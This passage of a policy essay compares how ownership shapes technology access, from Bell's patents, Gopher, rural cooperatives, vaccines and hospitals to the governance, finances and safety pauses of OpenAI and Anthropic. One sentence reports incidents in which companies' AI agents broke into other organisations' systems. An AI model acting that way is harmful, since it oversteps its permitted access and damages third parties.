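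Courts and regulators that force a company to share its patents usually also break it up, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two measures. In Bell's case, licensing was the only, or nearly the only, measure that changed its rivals' position. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured follow-on innovation by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. The published version (2020) used closely matched patents from outside Bell to estimate what would have happened without the decree.

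In the 2017 version, citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000, in the first five years. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, but those by large, old companies rose by only about 6%. This makes sense if large companies could already negotiate licences with Bell while small ones struggled to.

The decree failed at its original purpose, because innovation in telephone equipment did not increase. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's equipment. They also refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Rivals could use Bell's patents for free, but they had almost no one to sell to. All of the benefit came in other industries, where Bell did not control the customers.

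This doesn't prove that forced sharing has no drawbacks. The decree covered patents Bell already had, so it could not discourage those inventions, but a company that expected to give away its future inventions might well invest less in them. Bell did build less on its own patents afterwards, although others increased their use of them by more. Regulators limited the profit Bell could earn, which probably gave it less to lose than most companies would have. The decree also banned Bell from entering any industry outside telecommunications, which may have encouraged start-ups too, because they no longer had to worry about Bell as a future competitor.

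Both cases are about exclusive rights, and only indirectly about ownership. Bell was a private company before and after 1956, so a change of owner cannot explain the new inventions. Research on a Celera gene increased when Celera lost control of it, and would presumably have been higher from the start if Celera had given the sequence away. Ownership matters if companies are more eager than public bodies to claim and enforce exclusive rights. That is plausible, since a company's owners keep the proceeds, but public bodies sometimes want the money too.

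### A university charges and a laboratory doesn't

In early 1993 the leading way to find information on the internet was Gopher, which a handful of programmers at the University of Minnesota had released two years earlier. Users browsed menus of text files and could move from one computer to another without knowing where anything was stored. The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had created at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was much smaller. Public money supported both institutions.

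That spring, the university announced that for-profit users of Gopher would have to pay a licence fee. The fee ranged from hundreds to thousands of dollars, depending on the business, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016). The Gopher team told its angry users that the university was cutting budgets and could not justify spending more on the software without getting something in return. Many of those users had contributed code for free and felt betrayed. On 30 April, by contrast, CERN put its Web software in the public domain, so anyone could use it free of charge, as CJR's *"WorldWideWeb" software enters the public domain* (2013) recounts.

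Within about a year, the Web had overtaken Gopher. Bob Alberti, one of Gopher's programmers, told MinnPost that the fee "socially killed Gopher". According to the online dictionary VDict (2001), Berners-Lee wrote in his memoir that the university's legal missteps drove people away more than any technical limits did. How We Get To Next reports that many users stopped developing their Gopher systems to avoid paying. The university did not release the software under a free licence until 2000.

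The traffic figures make the fee look less decisive. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* reports that Gopher traffic grew by 997% in 1993, the year of the announcement, and that there were 6,958 known Gopher servers by April 1994. Gopher began to shrink only some months after the Web overtook it in mid-1994. If the fee alone had caused this decline, it should have started sooner. The Web was also growing far too fast to be explained by users leaving Gopher. Its share of traffic on the internet's main network rose from 0.002% in January 1993 to 0.25% in June.

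Much of that growth had to do with Mosaic, a Web browser that programmers at the University of Illinois released in early 1993. Mosaic could show pictures within a page and had a back button. It could also open Gopher menus, so people could switch to it without giving up Gopher. Gopher's users were asking for images too, but its team of about six people also had to answer their university's computer help line.

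The Web had other advantages over Gopher. People could put links anywhere in a Web page, whereas Gopher relied on administrators to maintain separate menus. New search engines covered the Web but often left out Gopher. Modems doubled in speed in 1994, which made pictures much less tedious to download.

The fee, CERN's decision and Mosaic arrived within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how Gopher would have done if it had stayed free. The evidence is largely a matter of timing, but the fee probably did most of its harm among the programmers and companies choosing which system to build on next. They had to consider what the university might charge in future as well as what it was charging then, whereas CERN had removed that worry for those building on the web.

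The case shows that a public institution can restrict a technology for much the same reason as a company. The University of Minnesota needed money, and it charged different users different prices, as a company might, by exempting nonprofit users. CERN, by contrast, had created the Web as a tool for its physicists and did not depend on selling it.

### Electricity for farms

How widely a technology spreads depends on whether others may build on it and whether someone will deliver it to people who are expensive to serve. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten homes in American towns and cities had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private utilities had built few lines to farms because a mile of line might reach hundreds of customers in a city but only two or three in the countryside.

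In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency that made low-interest loans to build rural power lines. The agency expected private utilities to do much of the work, but they showed little interest in its terms. Farmers instead formed cooperatives, which are owned by their customers, who elect the board and share any surplus. The cooperatives borrowed from the agency, built simpler and cheaper lines than the utilities had, and often bought electricity wholesale. By the mid-1950s, more than nine in ten farms had power.

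To illustrate what the loans could do with made-up numbers, suppose a mile of line costs $1,200 and serves three farms. Each farm pays $30 a year more than its electricity costs to supply, so the line brings in $90 a year. A utility that needs an 8% return would have to collect about $112 a year to recover its money over 25 years, so it wouldn't build the line. A cooperative with a 25-year loan at 3% would need only about $69 a year, so it could build it.

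A private utility with the same loan could also have built the line, so much of the apparent effect of cooperative ownership may be due to cheap federal loans. Ownership probably still made some difference, because a utility with limited staff and capital could usually earn more by expanding in a city, even if a rural line would have covered its costs. A cooperative's members wanted electricity on their own farms, so they had no better use for the money.

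The comparison has other weaknesses. The economy was recovering from the Depression, which would have made rural customers more attractive to private utilities even without the programme. Some utilities also began building rural lines once cooperatives threatened to take the territory. The cooperatives may therefore have helped bring electricity to some farms they never served, but there is no similar country without the programme to show how many farms would have waited, or for how long.

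### Vaccines at cost and vaccines for profit

The COVID-19 vaccines allow a comparison of developers who worked on the same problem at the same time. The University of Oxford designed one and licensed it to AstraZeneca, an ordinary drug company, which promised not to profit from it during the pandemic, or ever in poorer countries. Moderna and Pfizer, which worked with the German company BioNTech, sold theirs for profit.

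COVID-19 vaccine prices varied widely between developers. In December 2020 a Belgian minister briefly published the prices per dose that the European Union had agreed to pay: €1.78 to AstraZeneca, €12 to Pfizer and BioNTech, and $18 to Moderna. Prices also varied between buyers, even for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, despite AstraZeneca's promise to forgo profit. South Africa paid $5.25 a dose for it, around twice the European price, when it bought from the Serum Institute of India, a private company that made the vaccine under licence. Pfizer charged poorer countries much less than rich ones.

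The companies' output differed less than their prices. In 2021, AstraZeneca and its partners supplied about 2.5 billion doses, and Pfizer and BioNTech supplied more than 2 billion. Moderna, a much smaller company that had never sold a product, shipped about 800 million. Seeking a profit evidently did not stop Pfizer from producing on a very large scale, and may have helped it expand so quickly.

AstraZeneca said that about two-thirds of its COVID-19 vaccine supply reached low- and lower-middle-income countries. Moderna put its share at about a quarter, even though its figure also included upper-middle-income countries. Most of AstraZeneca's doses for poorer countries came from the Serum Institute, and most of those went to people in India. Licensing a huge manufacturer in a lower-middle-income country probably did as much for access as AstraZeneca's low price did.

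Governments could override any of these arrangements. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, its government held back exports of the Serum Institute's vaccine. COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had been counting on those doses and fell months behind. Rich countries had also ordered early and in bulk from every leading vaccine maker, whether or not the developer was making a profit.

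The vaccines also differed, which makes the pledge's effect hard to isolate. AstraZeneca's could be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, while Pfizer's at first needed storage at about -70°C, so AstraZeneca's would have suited many poorer countries at any price. It was also less effective in trials, and several rich countries restricted its use because of rare blood clots, which left more doses for other countries.

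Oxford's role suggests that a university can influence access to a technology without manufacturing it. Oxford considered letting many manufacturers make its vaccine, but instead gave AstraZeneca exclusive rights and obtained the no-profit promise as part of the deal. In late 2021, however, AstraZeneca announced that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders from richer countries.

### The same treatments under three kinds of owner

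Hospitals provide the best evidence on the effects of ownership itself, because American companies, non-profits and governments have run them side by side for decades. All three kinds of hospital hire doctors and nurses from the same schools and follow many of the same rules. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz, 2005) examines more than 30 services at urban hospitals between 1988 and 2000. It sorts the services by profitability, then estimates how likely each kind of hospital was to offer them, adjusting for the hospital's size, teaching status, region and local population.

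Open-heart surgery was reliably profitable because most patients were older people with good public insurance. Emergency psychiatric care usually lost money because many patients had poor insurance or none.

| Estimated share of hospitals offering the service | For-profit | Non-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable) | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Emergency psychiatric care (unprofitable) | 41% | 48% | 56% |
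| Home health care in 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
| Home health care in 1996, when it was very profitable | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |

Home health care is the most revealing of these services because its profitability changed. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid generously for it until a 1997 law cut the payments. For-profit hospitals had quickly added the service while it was profitable, and many dropped it after the cut. Between 1997 and 2000, the share of them offering it fell by 37.5 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for non-profits and 1.5 for government hospitals. Home care from a for-profit hospital was therefore much harder to get in 2000 than in 1996.

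Horwitz also tested whether the differences came from access to money. For-profit hospitals can sell shares, while non-profits can borrow on favourable tax terms and accept donations. If either advantage had been decisive, one type should have consistently bought more of the expensive equipment, but neither did. For-profit hospitals were more likely to have machines for breaking up kidney stones, for example, but the two types did not differ significantly in whether they had MRI scanners. Horwitz concludes that the hospitals had different aims, which supports the idea that a developer's aims matter separately from its budget.

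But non-profits seem to pursue those aims less when they compete with for-profits. From 1994 to 2000, non-profits were about 7 percentage points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care in areas where for-profits had at least a fifth of hospital admissions. Over the whole study, non-profits in those areas were also 5.4 points more likely to offer open-heart surgery. Horwitz and Nichols found a similar pattern in rural areas, where non-profits with more for-profit competitors offered more services that were profitable and fewer that were not. Government hospitals seemed less affected by the hospitals around them.

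The main weakness is that hospitals weren't assigned owners at random, so for-profit chains might have chosen areas where more people needed heart surgery. Horwitz checked for this by comparing hospitals within the same referral regions. The results largely held, though the gap between for-profits and non-profits in heart surgery became less certain. She could not learn much from hospitals that changed owners, because there were few of them and they were often in financial trouble beforehand. The survey also recorded only whether a hospital offered a service, not how many people received it or how good it was, so it cannot be used to test the prediction that non-profits cheat less on quality that patients can't see.

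The differences persisted in a later study by Horwitz and Nichols, summarised by Healthcare Economist (2022). For-profit hospitals were 31.5% more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3% for non-profits and 22.2% for government hospitals. These gaps were fairly modest. Healthcare Dive reports that for-profits were less likely to offer treatment for HIV and substance abuse. But the study could not show whether any type of hospital offered a better mix of services overall, according to Medical Economics.

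### How much carries over to AI

The genome case is most relevant to what other researchers can do with a finished model. A company that keeps its model's weights to itself, or publishes them under a licence that bans commercial use, could discourage follow-on work much as Celera did. However, a gene sequence costs almost nothing to copy and never goes out of date, so scientists could still make full use of Celera's genes in 2003. A frontier model released after two years of exclusive use would be far behind the newest ones, so a delay of the same length could set outsiders back more. But exclusive rights over a model soon matter less if rivals can build something just as good within months, which nobody could do with a gene.

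Bell's experience suggests that free access might help most in markets where the developer has no hold over the customers. For an AI developer, these could include medicine and engineering, where a start-up could use a powerful model's weights if it received them. Challenging the developer's main business would be much harder for the start-up if the developer also controlled the computing power or the apps through which most people used AI. Even with free weights, users would still have to pay for the expensive computers that AI models need for every answer, whereas Bell's patents and Celera's sequences cost nothing extra each time someone used them.

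The same difference makes the Web a limited guide to AI. CERN could afford to give its software away because every university or company that set up a website paid for its own server. An AI laboratory that published its model weights would be in a similar position, but one that offered a free chatbot would have to pay for each new user and could go bankrupt if the chatbot became popular. The University of Minnesota ran short of money to improve Gopher even though other people ran most of the servers. A public AI laboratory with a fixed budget and a popular product would face a much larger shortfall.

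Rural electrification is closer to hosted AI in this respect, since cooperatives had to pay for both the lines and the electricity. But a power line lasts for decades. In the earlier example, each of the three farms paid about $23 a year towards a 25-year loan. If the line had become obsolete after two years, each would have had to pay about $209 a year. Data centres last longer than the models that run on them, so a cooperative that ran other people's models might borrow on terms similar to those for power lines. One that trained its own frontier models would need new funding every year or two. Proposals for public AI laboratories, some of them modelled on CERN or the Manhattan Project, need to account for this recurring expense, and a later section discusses them.

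The vaccine case resembles AI when computing power is scarce. A low price does little for a country that has to wait for supply, and a government that controls the factories, or the data centres, can decide who is supplied first. The case also suggests that a university without the money to serve the public itself could still attach conditions when it licenses its work to a company. Oxford had a strong bargaining position because it owned a promising vaccine that AstraZeneca wanted, and a university would need something equally valuable to offer an AI company.

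Hospitals may be the closest match for an AI developer's everyday choices, since both have to decide which services are worth running and for whom. If the pattern holds, companies will be quick to launch profitable AI products and to drop those that stop making money, while public bodies will be more willing to support unprofitable ones, such as a model for a language with few speakers. But the largest machines in Horwitz's study cost between $1 million and $2 million, so her finding that access to capital made little difference can't be extended to a technology that needs thousands of times as much. Competition may also put more pressure on AI non-profits than it did on hospitals, because a hospital mostly competes with its neighbours, while AI customers can reach a rival's model from anywhere.

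The historical evidence is weakest on dangerous uses. Wider access to gene sequences, rural electricity or vaccines was almost entirely good, so it is reasonable to count any delay as a loss. But if an AI model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or design a weapon, some of the people a restriction excludes should not have access to it. Both caution and profit can give a developer reason to spread a technology more slowly than CERN spread the Web, as with OpenAI's decision to offer only hosted access to GPT-3.

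## Have mission-based legal structures changed what AI companies do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and both gave people other than ordinary investors some power to hold them to that promise. Google DeepMind has a similar mission statement but belongs to Alphabet, a conventional company. All three build frontier models, compete for the same researchers and spend heavily on computing power. Like American hospitals, they do similar work under different kinds of owner. However, three companies are a tiny sample, and none is still a non-profit.

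### Why the money came from investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only a little over $130 million in donations. That would barely have covered the training of GPT-4, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 had cost more than $100 million. Donors would also have had to pay for training its successor and for the computers to run the models for users.

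American universities once led non-profit work on AI, but companies now produce 90.2% of notable models, according to *Is Another AI Possible* (Rahman, 2025). It reports $109.1 billion of private investment in AI in 2024, about 20 times the $5.3 billion of public spending. These totals cover much more than training frontier models, and they don't show whether governments could have spent more. Still, a laboratory that wanted to stay at the frontier needed either outside investors or a very profitable parent company.

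In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for privileged access to OpenAI's language models and a chance to steer the work, according to Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*. The paper calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" from then on, but this description omits the great deal of power that OpenAI's employees turned out to have.

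### The dismissal OpenAI's board could not sustain

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase its profits, so they could make a decision that investors opposed.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but could not keep him out. The dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts, and Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable equity, pressed for his return. About 700 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

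Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman, but if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI made such a departure much more likely, because it gave Microsoft a reason to intervene and gave the staff shares to protect. Researchers at a laboratory funded only by donations would have had no shares to protect, though they could still have left for better-paid jobs.

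The episode is weaker evidence about whether profit defeated safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still dispute why the board acted, and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. If the board's quarrel with Altman was mainly about his honesty, it might have happened at an ordinary company too.

The people guarding a company's mission can do too much, according to legal research summarised in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, although critics of mission-based structures usually worry that they will be too timid. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits,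 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company permanent rights, so the directors' decision ended up securing the sales they opposed.

On this account, OpenAI's directors failed in much the same way, since they removed a chief executive partly over safety and were then replaced by a board more acceptable to investors. Only three companies in the research have had guardians of this kind, so two failures are weak evidence of a pattern, but they suggest that a legal power is of little use if exercising it once destroys the support it depends on.

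### What OpenAI's new form changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and so indirectly its chief executive. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many people sit on both boards, and that many of them joined after Altman's return. A foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would therefore often be overruling a decision they had just helped make.

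The change also removed the cap on investors' profits, which matters most if AI is transformative. To use made-up numbers, if investors put in $10 with a cap of 100 times their investment and the company paid out $1,000, the old rules would give investors all of it, while the foundation's 26% stake now gives it $260. If the company paid out $10,000, the non-profit would get $9,000 under the old rules but only $2,600 with the 26% stake. The real caps varied between investors, and the foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI's original structure promised the public most of the gains if they were very large, and the new structure gives up much of that in exchange for a stake that also has value in ordinary cases.

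Outsiders have had little success enforcing OpenAI's original mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. His suit failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, so that claim remains undecided.

State attorneys general have more influence. OpenAI reached an agreement with them in October 2025 as part of its restructuring. But if the new structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, Jesse Fried, a legal scholar quoted in Fortune (2026), would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement. That is a guess, but OpenAI also changed its legal form in 2019 when it needed money.

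### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. They set up their company as a public benefit corporation and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, with votes divided as follows:

| Holder | Votes on ordinary shareholder matters | Say over the seven directors |
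|---|---|---|
| Founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% | Majority of votes for three seats |
| Public investors and other Class A holders | 49.9% between them | Minority of votes for the same three seats |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | None | Elects and removes the other four |
| Business partners with Class N shares | None | None |

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the founders' 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. The founders hold their special share through a company, Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. A majority of them normally decides how to cast the whole 50.1%, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't control it alone. If they cannot reach a majority, the special share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. A split among the founders is therefore one of the few situations in which public investors could decide the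 outcome.

Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to keep training and the founders disagree. The trust cannot order a pause, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that it cannot dismiss Amodei directly either. It would first have to persuade its four directors, or replace them with people who agreed. Those four could then outvote the other three, order the pause and appoint a new chief executive if Amodei refused. The founders' 50.1% would not help them, because it doesn't apply to the trust's four seats.

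But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the October filing on his blog, thezvi. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which have votes only on certain special matters. He says the number of votes each employee gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who had given away the most would often have the most say.

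OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rules give its staff a formal way to do something similar if the founders support them. The trust therefore has less power the more united the founders and employees are. But outside trustees are presumably most useful when a united company is wrong about a dangerous model.

Public investors have much less power. Even if they all wanted Anthropic to release models faster, the founders could outvote them, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority of the board. Investors could sell their shares, but that wouldn't change who controls the vote.

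The listing did make it easier for smaller investors to sue over the balancing duty. Under the Delaware law described earlier, investors used to need 2% of Anthropic's shares to sue, worth about $22 billion at the listing price. Now that the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. They could claim that Anthropic is neglecting its mission or that it is neglecting profit. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Delaware's attorney general can't sue a benefit corporation for drifting from its purpose, though Nevada's can.

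Founder control can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. Class A holders would then elect the three remaining directors, and the trust would keep its four. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, so replacing it would take longer.

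Before the listing, critics doubted that the trust had real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms Anthropic had not published. The trust's designers, who called it a "modest experiment", had defended this arrangement on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as a safeguard for investors. A large enough majority of shareholders could override the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time. The published filing answers the complaint about secrecy better than the one about power, because shareholders, now mainly the founders and their staff, can still overrule the trustees.

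### The bill for computing power

Anthropic's unusual rules did not stop it from raising money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. But Anthropic priced them at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and sold more than it had planned, The Tech Portal reports. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and a private sale to companies including Nvidia and Microsoft brought the total to $107.3 billion.

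Nobody knows how investors would have valued Anthropic if it had a conventional legal structure. They may not mind paying for the mission, or they may expect it to cost them very little. Mowshowitz thinks the filing encourages them to expect a low cost by playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

Anthropic needs to raise money. In its amended registration statement of 2 November, it reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Its net loss was $104 billion, but most of that came from accounting changes reflecting the company's rising value. The operating loss, which excludes those changes, was about $1.3 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion, more than half of all operating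 expenses.

Anthropic has signed contracts that commit it to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. About half of that is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due within 12 months of September. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may owe under agreements without fixed amounts.

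Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter. A full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due within 12 months. Its $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments, plus everything raised at the listing, would cover a little over a quarter of the $895.4 billion. The true figure is lower because existing shareholders sold some of the shares and kept the proceeds. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

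This makes caution expensive no matter who controls the board. The payments due within 12 months total about $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic owes much of its cloud bill "regardless of actual usage", so leaving all the capacity idle for two weeks could waste up to $2.7 billion. A real pause would cost less, because the company could use some of the computers to serve customers. But even directors with no financial interest in Anthropic have to keep it solvent, so the contracts give them a reason to want the next model on time.

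The same contracts give power to companies that have no votes. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Mowshowitz says both receive non-voting shares, and he quotes reporting that Anthropic will spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Both also compete with Anthropic. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, about 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft also had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

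Alphabet differs from mission-based companies mainly because it has no outside body guarding a mission and no legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit. Its founders hold shares with extra votes, a form of control that Whitehead credits Alphabet and Meta with pioneering, so founders who can outvote public shareholders are not unique to mission-based companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had spent years seeking greater independence from Google, and that Google had ended the talks.

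Alphabet can pay for much of its AI work with profits from its other businesses, especially advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on persuading investors that their next model will sell. A mission-based company may therefore face more immediate commercial pressure than a conventional one, so it is risky to attribute any difference between them to legal form.

### Do the different structures lead to different decisions?

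Lévesque (2026) compares the three companies with one another, and OpenAI with its own earlier forms, in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She concludes that all of them put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. She argues that this happens because AI requires so much capital that every developer has to satisfy the people who supply it, regardless of the commitments in its founding documents.

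Anthropic's finances fit that explanation well. But similar behaviour by three companies could mean either that legal form has no effect or that it has an effect until competition becomes too strong. Horwitz's evidence on non-profit hospitals with for-profit competitors fits the second possibility.

It is also hard to tell when a company has chosen its mission over money, because being careful can be good for business. The best evidence would be decisions that clearly hurt the company and that its investors had no reason to want. Two episodes from 2026 come close, and they support opposite conclusions.

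In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, supporters compared this commitment to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if its rivals did not.

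Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation, since the company was growing very fast and would file for its listing in June. But a non-profit that feared AI might have made the same decision if it believed, as the RAND race model implies, that pausing was pointless unless other developers paused too. The rule may also have worked badly. Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, argues that a fixed limit tempts a company to misreport how close it is to that limit.

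These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict the same decision at about the same time. It is clearer that Anthropic's legal form never required the promise. The promise was a company policy that Anthropic could rewrite, and Delaware law leaves its directors wide discretion. If the anonymous blog's dates are right, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April, two months after the change. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a board with a trust majority would do.

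In the second episode, in the summer, both companies paused some of their training. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held off its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were probably costly, given computing contracts of this size and rivals close behind, but neither company's total cost is public.

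The pauses are a real problem for the claim that companies always put money first. But they followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems (covered in a later section). A conventional company would also have had good reasons to stop, including lawsuits, angry customers and the danger of a worse accident. OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different structures but reacted similarly at about the same time, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than either company's structure.

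If a company paused before any accident, while its rivals continued and nobody outside was demanding a pause, that would be much better evidence that a mission-based structure works. Anthropic seems to have ruled out the broadest version of such a pause. Amodei called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it wants the other steps to apply to everyone. This is consistent with the February change and the race models' predictions.

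The filing also warns that the public benefit purpose could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon business opportunities, and that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' short-, medium- or long-term interests. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so such warnings reveal little about what Anthropic will do. But if Anthropic does put safety first, the warnings could make it harder for investors to claim that it misled them.

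Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models may be a stronger sign of independence, because it put business with the US government at risk. Axios wrote that the dispute had arguably renewed attention to the company's status as a public benefit corporation. But the founders' convictions could explain the dispute as well as that legal status could, and they would presumably have the same convictions if they controlled an ordinary company.

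Some insiders see little difference between the two companies. Sharma and Monalisa report in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither was acting responsibly. Some of Anthropic's current researchers publicly echoed parts of his concern. Coxon is one person, and someone who resigns in protest is unlikely to be a typical employee, but he has worked under both structures, which few of the people debating them have done.

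### Giving away money instead of access

Mission-based structures may have a clearer effect on who gets the profits. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion, making the foundation one of the richest charities in the world. It said it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI, but gave no deadline. By December 2025 it had awarded its first grants, which totaled about $40 million and went to roughly 200 American non-profits.

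A conventional company would not have had to give a charity a quarter of its shares, so this money is one consequence of OpenAI's non-profit origins that competition has not erased. Grants from it do not widen access to AI, since funding a clinic does not lower the price of ChatGPT or change which countries OpenAI serves. But they can help people whom cheaper AI would not, such as someone who has lost a job to automation and has little use for a chatbot.

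The stake also gives the foundation a conflict of interest, because it is responsible for putting the mission first but would have less money for its charitable work whenever doing so lowered OpenAI's value. If delaying a dangerous model cut that value by 10%, a foundation with $130 billion of shares would lose $13 billion, about half of what it has promised to spend. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict because they own no shares, but they also lose no money if they make a bad decision.

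Anthropic plans to give money away too. In October 2026 it announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund if stockholders approved. At the listing price, those shares would be worth between $55 billion and $75 billion, depending on whether one counts shares not yet issued. The founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic says that a total of roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good.

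The founders' pledges do not depend on Anthropic's legal form, since the owners of any company can promise their shares to charity. The fund is less independent than OpenAI's foundation, because it sits within the company and its shares will carry no votes. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has said little about what the fund will support. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge. The company has suggested that the fund might pay money to "specific populations" but has not yet explained who would choose them.

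## Why do some developers publish their models, and how quickly do others catch up?

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to give away money, but they keep the weights of their best models private. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, by contrast, have let outsiders download models that cost millions of dollars to train. All three companies seek profit, yet the profit-seeking monopolist in the earlier pricing example would never have done this.

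### What a developer can publish

Developers vary in how much of a model they publish. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a well-known definition of open-source software, counts an AI system as open source only if its developer releases the weights, the code, and either the training data or a detailed description of that data (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025). Releasing only the weights falls well short of this standard.

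| What the developer offers | What others can do | What a company gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Use the model on the developer's terms | Revenue, and data about its users | Little, though rivals can study the answers |
| A paper | Try the same method, if they can afford it | Credibility, and staff who want to publish | Its lead in ideas |
| Training code | Train a similar model with less trial and error | Outside improvements, and sales of related products | Part of its engineering advantage |
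| Training data | Skip much of the work of collecting their own | Credibility with researchers | A resource that rivals lacked |
| Weights | Run and modify the model themselves | Users who build on its technology | Control over price and use |

Ben Cottier, a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how much some of these releases help others in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He thought that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of larger models, other developers would have taken about six months to discover the same things. OpenAI also published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, which saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3 by about two months, but Meta's by only two weeks, probably because Meta had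 more engineers and money. These are all rough guesses, and the six-month estimate could be anywhere from one to 18 months.

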